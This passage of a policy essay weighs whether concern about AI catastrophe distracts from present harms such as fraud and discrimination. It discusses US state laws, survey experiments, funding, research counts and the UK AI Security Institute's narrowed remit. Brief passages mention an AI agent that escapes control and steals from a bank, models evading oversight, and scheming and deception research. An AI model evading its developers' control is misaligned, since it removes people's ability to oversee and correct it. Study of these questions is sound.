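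Lohn suggests that officials ask for more than a single number. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides alone, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know that only one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief", in the technical sense, is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 reflects what you don't know about those three sides.

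An expert's opinion about AI can be expressed as three numbers that add up to one: how certain the expert is that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. An expert who says "25%" might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which is a confident statement that a catastrophe is unlikely but quite possible. Or they might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The first two numbers are still in a ratio of 1 to 3, which gives 25%, but this expert has almost no evidence either way. An official who heard the second answer would have good reason to fund research before anything expensive.

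Where everyone is ignorant, almost any disaster someone can imagine is highly plausible, so selecting by Plausibility alone would put far too many disasters on the list.

### Losses without an agreed price

Calculating expected loss also requires a common unit for L. Fraud losses are already measured in dollars, but discrimination and the loss of rights are not. An economist could estimate the wages that an applicant lost because biased software rejected her. That estimate would leave out the wrong of judging her by her race, and it would make discrimination against a surgeon count for more than the same discrimination against a cleaner. If officials leave discrimination out because they can't price it, they in effect set its cost at zero.

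Kasirzadeh describes how American regulators between the 1960s and the 1980s relied heavily on measurable outcomes and cost-benefit analysis, an approach that often struggles with harms that are hard to quantify. She contrasts it with the US National Environmental Policy Act, which emphasises public participation and open decisions. A government that followed that model for AI could ask the people at risk how much different losses matter to them. Their answers wouldn't supply a value for L, but they could support a ranking.

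Even when everyone accepts the dollar figures, a total doesn't show how the loss is distributed. A $20 billion loss shared equally is $100 each for 200 million people but $100,000 each for 200,000 people, some of whom will lose their homes. Economists sometimes give more weight to losses that fall on poorer people, but choosing the weights is a moral decision, and Whittaker's complaint was about who gets to make such decisions. Officials could at least publish the number of victims and the typical loss beside each total, so that readers can apply their own weights.

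### Deaths and dollars in the law

California and New York have put a definition of catastrophe into law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

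The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be a serious crime if a person did it. The crimes include murder, extortion and theft by false pretense.

New York reached almost the same definition in two steps. The earlier text of its RAISE Act, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, defined "critical harm" as 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that a 2026 amendment replaced the term with "catastrophic risk" and required the harm to come from a single incident. The final wording, quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, lowers the threshold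 for deaths and serious injuries to more than 50 people. The amendment therefore widened the definition for sudden disasters but narrowed it for slow ones, because of the single-incident condition. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under these definitions, an AI agent that escaped control and stole $1.1 billion from one bank would have caused a catastrophe, but a year of separate frauds that cost millions of people $20 billion would not count as one. Most such frauds would also be excluded because people run them and use AI only as a tool. Even added together, the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures for 2025 come to less than $1 billion.

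A harder case would be one unsupervised agent that cheated a million people of $2,000 each. SB 53 defines "property" but not "single incident", so a court would have to decide whether this was one incident or a million. Discrimination, such as rejecting people for loans or jobs, is outside the definition at any scale because it isn't among the kinds of model conduct the definition lists.

The single-incident condition has practical justifications. An incident has a date and usually a cause, so a regulator can ask one developer what went wrong. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and it would be hard to say when that period began for a harm that built up over several years. Some reporting duties also begin well below the catastrophic threshold, since a developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person.

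These acts are only part of state AI law. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals deal with matters such as bias and discrimination.

The statutory definition would still be a bad basis for ranking harms. A disaster that barely passed the $1 billion threshold would have to happen 20 times a year to match the losses from fraud in the invented example. Anyone defending the acts by expected loss must therefore rely on disasters much larger than the minimum. The acts are easier to defend on the ground that a few identifiable companies can prevent this kind of harm.

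### Whether present harms can add up to a catastrophe

Both states exclude harm that accumulates, and so do some philosophers. Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of bad ones. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken economies and political institutions over years, until an event that people would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Fraud and deepfakes would then matter both for the harm they do now and because they make a catastrophe more likely.

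She uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another, to explain how this could happen. A disturbance begins in one place, such as a fault in one company's AI model, and spreads to connected systems, which build on the faulty output and make the errors larger. Eventually the damage passes a threshold and the whole system changes abruptly. In the decisive version, one superintelligent machine that can reach everything causes all this, while in the accumulative version, many ordinary AI systems each damage their own part of society and the damage combines.

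Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust what they see and hear turn on one another instead of helping to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

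Some links in this story have evidence behind them. The present harms are real, although smaller than those in the story. Failures do spread through connected systems. Kasirzadeh cites research on electricity grids, where losing one power station can bring down others, and on automated trading, where a small error can set off a chain of responses. She also cites studies in which people censored themselves because they thought someone might be watching. Each finding supports one mechanism, mostly in systems that have little to do with recent AI.

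The links between one harm and another are mostly assumptions. The story holds only if deepfakes reduce trust so far that people won't cooperate during a blackout, and if unemployment makes that worse. Hazra and colleagues similarly suggest that replacing workers with AI could weaken the control people have through voting, spending and taking part in society, but they argue for this link and don't measure it. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to build models of these interactions and check them against historical data and experiments.

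The hypothesis also requires damage to build up faster than people repair it. Societies do respond to harm. X, for example, restricted Grok's image editing within days. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes the overall trend is downward. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but most of the disruption it caused has passed, so it gives little reason to think a collapse would be permanent.

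Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity makes the hypothesis more realistic than stories about a single rogue machine, and she calls for monitoring to detect early warning signs. But she does not specify those signs. Until someone does, almost any bad news about AI could seem to confirm the hypothesis, and a period of calm would not count against it.

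Accepting the hypothesis wouldn't remove the familiar entries from official lists. The disaster in Kasirzadeh's story begins with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and AI-designed pathogens are among the background threats. In her story, preventing the attack would prevent the collapse, at least for a while.

The hypothesis is least useful as an argument for ranking discrimination higher. Kasirzadeh includes discriminatory profiling among the conditions that weaken society, but no step in her scenario depends on it, and she notes that not every social risk could threaten humanity. Critics who want discrimination higher on the lists have a better argument in Müller and Spielkamp's appeal to rights, which doesn't depend on what discrimination leads to.

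In the invented example, if accumulated fraud raised the annual probability of the $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, it would add $1 billion in expected costs to fraud's direct cost of $20 billion. It would have to raise the probability by 0.2 points to double that direct cost. Nobody has a sound basis for either figure, so critics who rely on accumulation are making the kind of estimate they object to for bioweapons. Researchers could start by measuring, for example, whether people who have recently seen many deepfakes are less likely to follow a genuine emergency warning.

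## Whether the two agendas compete for attention, money and law

The third premise of the distraction argument is that catastrophic risks and present harms draw on the same limited attention, money and legislative time. Scarcity alone doesn't prove this. Someone who begins to worry about an AI catastrophe might worry less about something unrelated to AI, or become warier of AI in general and worry more about biased software. Donors and parliaments could react either way, so the premise needs separate evidence for attention, money and legislative time.

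### Public attention

The most direct test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics.

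Participants then rated existential and immediate harms. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one. They came to think this wording mixed up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

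The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P value |
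|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact if they occur | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they occur | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
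| Their likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance alone, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

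Six of the seven estimates are positive, including the only significant one. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in May, would have been significant without the adjustment and narrowly misses with it. The June experiment did not replicate this fall. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 suggests that the true effect was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. However, half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the June experiment could not have detected a distraction effect confined to Britain.

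Participants in June also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd given that one is a threat to humanity's existence and the other includes bias and job losses. This may only be because people struggle to rate such different things on one ten-point scale.

These are good experiments about opinion, but participants using a rating scale can give every harm ten points, whereas the organisers of a two-day summit have to leave things out. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank risks, which is closer to a real choice, but they use the ratings to test the distraction hypothesis. The headlines also took only a few minutes to read, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

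In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to chatbots, likewise treats the result only as evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves open how such discussion affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

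Arvind Narayanan, who criticised extinction forecasts with Sayash Kapoor, responded to the experiments by saying publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also thinks the coalitions of advocates who influence policy have not been distracted. In his view, the two camps have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order, although they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

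According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee's examples of near-term security risks were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. They did not include discrimination or labour. Legislators can therefore accept the distraction argument and still leave out half of the critics' concerns.

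### Policy and publicity in 2023

Erich Grunewald, whose analysis Swoboda and colleagues relied on, looked beyond opinion surveys for displacement, examining new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. His data end in late 2023, so they cover only the first months after the open letters. He works in AI governance and says he is closer to the catastrophic-risk camp.

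On policy, Grunewald cited Biden's order as evidence that concern about extinction had not crowded out present harms. The order covered several of them, and Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and deception in elections. Grunewald counted the Bletchley summit as evidence for the critics but, like Swoboda and colleagues, excused much of its focus because the meeting was international.

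The order was a weak test of scarcity, because drafters can always make an executive order longer. The bills were also weak evidence, since a legislator can introduce one with little effort. The scarce resources in a legislature are committee time and votes. To test whether catastrophic risk displaces present harms there, a researcher would have to look for bills on present harms that stalled while bills on catastrophic risk advanced, and then find out why.

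Grunewald used a simple statistical model of search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, allowing for general interest in AI. Most of the effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they normally vary, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, rose by 0.3. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, a small but statistically distinguishable effect.

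Grunewald admitted that the model was not accurate. It assumes that nothing outside it affects two topics at once, but a television interview could do so by prompting viewers to look up both extinction and the critic who dismissed it. Copyright searches are also a poor guide, since most have nothing to do with AI.

AI ethics advocates on Twitter gained followers at least as fast during the coverage of extinction risk as before it, and Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Narayanan each gained a sudden burst of them. The controversy gave these well-known critics publicity, but they may have won much of it by arguing against doom. People who followed Whittaker for her reply to Geoffrey Hinton, for example, did not necessarily learn anything about software that manages workers.

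Environmentalism has a longer history of the same rivalry, between air pollution and climate change. Air pollution contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide, yet climate change gets more attention in international politics. Grunewald cites the researcher Santosh Harish, who doubts that climate change was a distraction. Harish argues that rich countries began to care about it only after they had air pollution under control, and that poor countries never forgot about pollution. But as Grunewald points out, pollution could have fallen in rich countries even if climate change had drawn effort away from it, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

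He cautiously concluded that the pieces of evidence, though each was weak, together gave some reason to think that concern about existential risk had not yet reduced attention or resources for present harms. He also came to think the question unimportant, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. If extinction by AI were practically impossible, any money spent on preventing it would be wasted, and if it had a one in ten chance of happening within decades, almost everyone would want preventing it to be among the top priorities. This argument is right about priorities, but it leaves out Whittaker's complaint about who gets heard, which agreement on probabilities would not resolve.

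### Money

Grunewald's grant figures are more informative than his other evidence because grant money is scarce. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of news about extinction, it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the open letters.

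Later pledges are much larger. In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation announced Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that promised $500 million over five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) describes the coalition's aim as reducing wealthy AI developers' control over how the technology evolves, which is close to what AI ethics researchers have asked for since 2023. The first grants followed in 2026. According to the website Causeartist, DAIR and the AI Now Institute were among the organisations that received $500,000 each.

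The pledge comes to $100 million a year and has to cover the arts, education, democracy and security as well as labour. The foundations might have spent some of that money on similar work anyway. Even so, talk of catastrophe seems unlikely to have left the critics' organisations without donors.

A fair test would compare these sums with funding for work on catastrophic risk. If that funding had grown faster, the critics' share would have shrunk even as their income rose. Whether that counts as displacement depends on where the extra money came from. Ford and MacArthur have long supported civil rights and social justice, while much of the money for safety research comes from donors influenced by effective altruism. If extinction dropped out of the news, a donor who gives to prevent it would not necessarily give to a group that audits hiring software instead. Private money therefore probably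 moves between the two causes less than the premise implies.

When a single ministry pays for both kinds of work from one public budget, an official can move a post from one to the other. The British institute set up around the Bletchley summit, which now excludes bias from its remit, is therefore a better place to look for displacement than any foundation's accounts.

### Research

It is easier to count research papers than to measure how ministers spend their time. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The models, which were given only titles and abstracts, classified 4,226 papers as AI ethics and 2,182 as AI safety. The study defined safety much as AI companies do in their own safety frameworks.

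Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of everything accepted, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers also grew, from 318 to 1,213, and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. Safety overtook ethics in 2025 because it grew faster. At the large technical conferences, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%, which is the closest these figures come to showing displacement. A paper count can't show whether safety caused that fall. Finding out would require following individual researchers to see whether people who used to publish on fairness had switched to safety, perhaps because it offered better jobs.

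Silva's main argument is about race. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities in its abstract, and only eight mention race at all. Silva acknowledges that this result depends partly on definitions. The models classifying the papers were told to put social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem, so a typical paper on racial bias in a chatbot could not have counted as a safety paper. Silva therefore also checked the papers' wording, regardless of category, and found that only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. This is better evidence that safety researchers rarely treat racial harm as their subject.

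The study also found that few safety papers focus on catastrophe, contrary to the common belief that it dominates the field. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about biological risk, scheming and deception, tests of dangerous capabilities, or controlling AI systems that resist oversight. Only one was mainly about biological risk. 72% were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming, or training models to behave as their developers intend.

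The 1.3% probably understates how much of the field's work concerns catastrophe. The count assigns each paper one main topic, and many researchers study interpretability in the hope of catching a dangerous model before it acts. The count also leaves out preprints and company reports, where developers publish most of their tests for biological and cyber risks. But these papers would be poor evidence for critics who want to argue that catastrophe has taken over academic research. They fit better with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view that most technical safety work has no special link to catastrophe.

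Ethics research is uneven too. Fairness and discrimination account for 42% of the ethics papers, but only 58 papers, or 1.4%, are mainly about labour and the people who prepare data. None of the study's 39 categories is for fraud. These gaps suggest that computer scientists neglect some present harms for reasons that have little to do with extinction, though economists and criminologists, who publish elsewhere, may study them.

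Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stay within one camp. They defined safety research more broadly, including work on robustness and explainability, and counted nearly equal numbers of safety papers (2,874) and ethics papers (2,959). Silva counted almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. The two studies cover different sets of conferences, but a claim that one field is crowding out the other clearly depends on where researchers draw the border between them.

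Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship links separate safety researchers from ethics researchers. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of such pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two groups. The figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from a few people who write many papers with many colleagues.

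Separate networks are not evidence of competition. Cardiologists and dermatologists seldom write papers together, but they don't compete for patients. Separation does make joint work harder to organise, and an official who consults one network may hear little about what people in the other know.

### Laws that could serve both

Catastrophic-risk researchers often reply that the two agendas complement each other. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, published before ChatGPT existed, argues that it is a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, calls for a joined-up approach so that specialists do not work inefficiently in isolation. The reply is most persuasive when researchers name a law that both camps would want.

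Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, use the "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law, to explain how such laws could come about. In such an agreement, people support the same rule for different reasons and agree not to settle which reason is right. They think this is suitable when a disagreement looks impossible to resolve soon and a practical problem is urgent. Their best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments could accept without sharing a theory of where rights come from.

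They suggested four subjects for such agreements: how researchers should publish work that others could misuse, military AI, the protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on technology that secretly steers people's behaviour. For example, two people could vote for the same bill against disinformation, one to protect next year's election and the other because he thinks a society unable to agree on facts could not respond to a dangerous AI system.

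Stix and Maas also argued from history that divided experts lose influence. A public quarrel in 2003 about what nanotechnology could do reduced that field's debate to a caricature. By contrast, scientists who agreed on specific goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. A few chosen cases can't show that unity made the difference, but the mechanism is plausible, since a minister can use a public disagreement between two groups of experts as an excuse to do nothing.

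They acknowledged that an agreement that leaves out the reasons for it may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also be only a slogan, such as "developers should be responsible", which hides the disagreement and obliges nobody to do anything. They therefore recommended agreeing on specific policies, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, proposed that both camps use the methods companies already use to manage risk. A chemical company, for example, plans both for spills this year and for its whole business becoming unviable, without treating them as rival concerns. Sætra and Danaher's tentative chart of AI risks rates extinction as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and discrimination as almost certain but lower in overall impact.

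The chart does not commit anyone to acting on every risk. A government could tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else through insurance, or ban the activity that causes it. The two camps might agree to acknowledge the risk of extinction but tolerate it for now. Or they might support one law that covers both sets of risks while politicians are still interested in AI.

The chart needs estimates of likelihood, which the two camps disagree about most, so it would do more to organise the dispute than to settle it. Some critics would also probably refuse to fill it in with longtermists. Sætra and Danaher quote Bender's view that people concerned with existential risk are "not natural allies", and they note that Gebru traces longtermism to eugenics. But supporting the same clause in a bill requires much less goodwill, and Sætra and Danaher think a limited truce might be possible on subjects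 such as audits and military AI.

Audits are the shared measure that both papers' logic supports most clearly, because an independent auditor needs many of the same things whatever the harm, including access to the system, records of how the company trained and tested it, and legal protection against retaliation. Roytburg and Miller go further and suggest joint tests that would require a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. They also point out that interpretability tools developed for safety research could help auditors find the source of a bias.

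An incident-reporting law could serve both agendas if it required two kinds of report. The first would follow a sudden event such as a break-in, as under SB 53. The second would provide regular statistics, because the effects of biased hiring software appear only when someone compares thousands of decisions.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful. It works best for medium-sized harms that a court can trace. A company that cloned voices for fraudsters could repay the victims, but no company could pay for a pandemic. Once potential damages exceed what a company owns, raising them further doesn't make it more careful. This is one reason catastrophic-risk researchers also want rules that apply before any harm occurs. Discrimination is hard to prove, so liability would help much more if rejected applicants could see how the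 software had scored them.

Whistleblower protection needs the least adaptation to serve both agendas. An engineer who finds that a model helps with pathogens and an engineer who finds that it gives older applicants lower scores face the same risk of losing their jobs. A law that protected only disclosures about catastrophic danger would leave the second engineer exposed, and extending it to cover both would not weaken protection for the first.

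### Where the agendas conflict

Few people can test advanced models. Suppose a government institute has 20 engineers and gets access to a new model two weeks before its release. If all of them test whether it helps with cyberattacks, nobody checks whether it gives worse advice to speakers of a minority dialect. Biologists and discrimination lawyers do not compete for the same posts, but both need engineers who can run the model and analyse its output. Shared software would reduce the work each test takes, but the institute would still have to choose which tests to run. Hiring more engineers would help, if the government could match what AI companies pay.

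The two agendas also conflict over who has to obey the rules. Catastrophic-risk laws such as California's SB 53 apply only above a threshold of computing power. That makes sense if only a few very capable models could help someone make a weapon, and it spares small firms the paperwork. But "nudifying" apps and voice-cloning software can run on small models. Lowering the threshold enough to cover them would bring in thousands of developers whose products have no bearing on bioweapons, and would give a regulator far more reports than it could read.

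Even the largest companies' rules about catastrophe may not cover discrimination. Silva notes that most frontier developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for a model that disadvantages Black users in housing or employment. The two exceptions are Nvidia, whose framework sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for review, and Cohere, whose framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. A law that only required companies to follow their own frameworks would therefore do little about bias at most of them.

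Many present harms also depend on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system rather than build it. The fault in the American hospital tool, for example, lay in the choice to predict costs and in how hospitals used the prediction, so a test of the technology would not have revealed it. Employers, banks and benefits offices make similar choices. Rules for developers do not cover these choices, and the EU has postponed the duties that would have applied to many of them.

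A legislature can pass separate laws for developers and deployers, but the two compete when there is time for only one. A law for developers affects a handful of companies, some of which say they want it, while a law for deployers affects almost every large employer in the country. If a joint bill had to be narrowed to win votes, legislators would probably cut the deployers' duties first, because far more businesses would lobby against them.

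Measures against one kind of harm can also cause another. Silva lists studies which found that detoxifying language models, filtering hate speech and training models to behave well harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A filter that mistakes their dialect for abuse harms these speakers while protecting other users. Auditing the filter for this error would improve it for everyone. But if catching more dangerous requests required blocking more harmless ones, someone would have to decide how many wrongly blocked users to accept for each dangerous request caught, and those users would have good reason to want a say.

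## What British, European and American bodies kept and dropped

In February 2025, British ministers openly removed bias from the remit of their AI institute. European drafters made a similar choice in the rules for the most capable models, as did the White House in its instructions to the agency that writes America's voluntary AI standards. All three kept biological weapons and cyberattacks in scope and gave discrimination less attention. If the distraction argument is right, worry about catastrophe should explain these choices, but security policy, deregulation and party politics are rival explanations.

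### The renaming of the British institute

Rishi Sunak's government gave the AI Safety Institute a very wide remit in November 2023. Its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas that early tests would probably cover: abilities useful to attackers, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and privacy harms. Officials also suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias.

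Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in July 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at a security conference in Munich. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose work would cover AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, among other subjects. Loss of control stayed in the remit, although the announcement did not feature it. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the MP Chi Onwurah that the government could not ignore the possibility of risks from the models themselves.

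Kyle justified dropping bias by saying his department was already dealing with it elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that systems are safe to adopt. Officials had likewise defended the Bletchley agenda by pointing to other forums. The defence is reasonable if the other programmes are of a similar size, but these were not. The government offered up to £400,000 when it opened the challenge in October 2023, whereas the taskforce that became the institute began with £100 million. The sums should differ, because testing frontier models costs far more than funding a few pilot projects, but a small grant competition can't replace a standing team of testers.

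UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed fast action on criminal misuse but was "deeply concerned" about the explicit removal of bias as a focus. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had once promised to address, and mentioned effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he also cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He argued that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, the largest internet platforms would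 decide that themselves.

The department told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination under the heading "Evaluation priorities", but it may still be a fair account of what the staff did. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start, and Kyle said the work would not change. If both men were right, the renaming displaced little research on bias. It did remove a published commitment that critics could have used to demand such research.

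### Why Britain dropped bias

The critics' best evidence that the focus on catastrophe was to blame is the announcement itself, in which officials contrasted bias with "the most serious risks posed by the technology", and so ranked discrimination as less serious. There was a similar sign in the government's plans for legislation. A witness told the UK Parliament in October 2025 that the government had described the scope of its promised AI bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

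Security policy explains the new list better than fear of mass death does. Sunak's government put bias into the remit in the autumn of 2023, when talk of extinction was at its height, and Kyle took it out in a speech about security and economic growth. The harms he kept include ordinary fraud and abuse images, which would not count as catastrophes under any of the definitions in California's or New York's law. Like bioweapons, these harms involve an offender whom the police or the intelligence services can pursue. A biased hiring tool usually has no such offender, only a supplier that built it carelessly and an employer that bought it.

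Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave a similar account in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), though he noted that the decision predated him. He said the name reflected AI's growing implications for national security and had probably helped to attract certain kinds of recruit. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* also interprets the change as a turn towards defence, but treats it as a reason for alarm, because frontier models have weaknesses that an enemy could exploit if armed forces rely on them.

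Dropping freedom of speech along with bias suggests that politics played a part, because neither has much to do with catastrophe. In Munich on the same day, the US vice-president, JD Vance, accused European governments of suppressing free speech. Earlier that week Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. The timing is suggestive, but no public document shows that ministers chose the wording to please Washington.

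Concern about catastrophe may have had an indirect effect. It led Britain to staff an institute with specialists in frontier models, and when ministers narrowed the institute's remit, bias was probably the subject furthest from those specialists' training.

The government's emphasis has shifted twice since then. In February 2026 Narayan described the Bletchley summit as an "insular, elite conversation" of about 250 people discussing the very long term. He preferred the summit he had just attended in India, where ministers talked about harms people were already experiencing. His examples were child safety and violence against women and girls, not discrimination. In October, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, he told Parliament that criminals were using deepfakes to defraud people and "nudification" tools to humiliate and blackmail them (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).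 But his new measures covered government cyber defences, major incidents involving AI agents, and the protection of essential services.

At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further, telling MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could improve themselves without human direction, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and proposed four international guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and keeping AI away from bad actors. None of them mentions discrimination. The fear of losing control clearly drives this agenda, but it doesn't explain a decision that Kyle made 21 months earlier.

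### Whether existing British law covers bias

Ministers' second answer to the critics is that existing law already covers present harms. Narayan told the human rights committee that the law treats AI like any other statistical method. The Equality Act bars employers and service providers from discriminating, whatever tools they use, so an employer is as liable when its software unlawfully rejects Black applicants as when a recruiter does. The Human Rights Act binds public bodies, which must also consider equality in their work. Data protection law applies wherever a system processes personal data.

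Onwurah asked whether anyone had checked this systematically. Narayan said he had "not seen a single look" at where the gaps in AI regulation were. His department had examined online safety, found that the law did not cover some chatbots, and sought powers to include them. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had done the same.

The regulators were fairly satisfied with their powers but less satisfied with their resources. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the commission's budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed for its legal duties (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). She said this amounted to a 35% cut over ten years, during which the commission had also taken on new work. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported having about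 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. It is investigating X over Grok's images, so the British regulator that handles sexual deepfakes has much more technical help than the one that handles discrimination.

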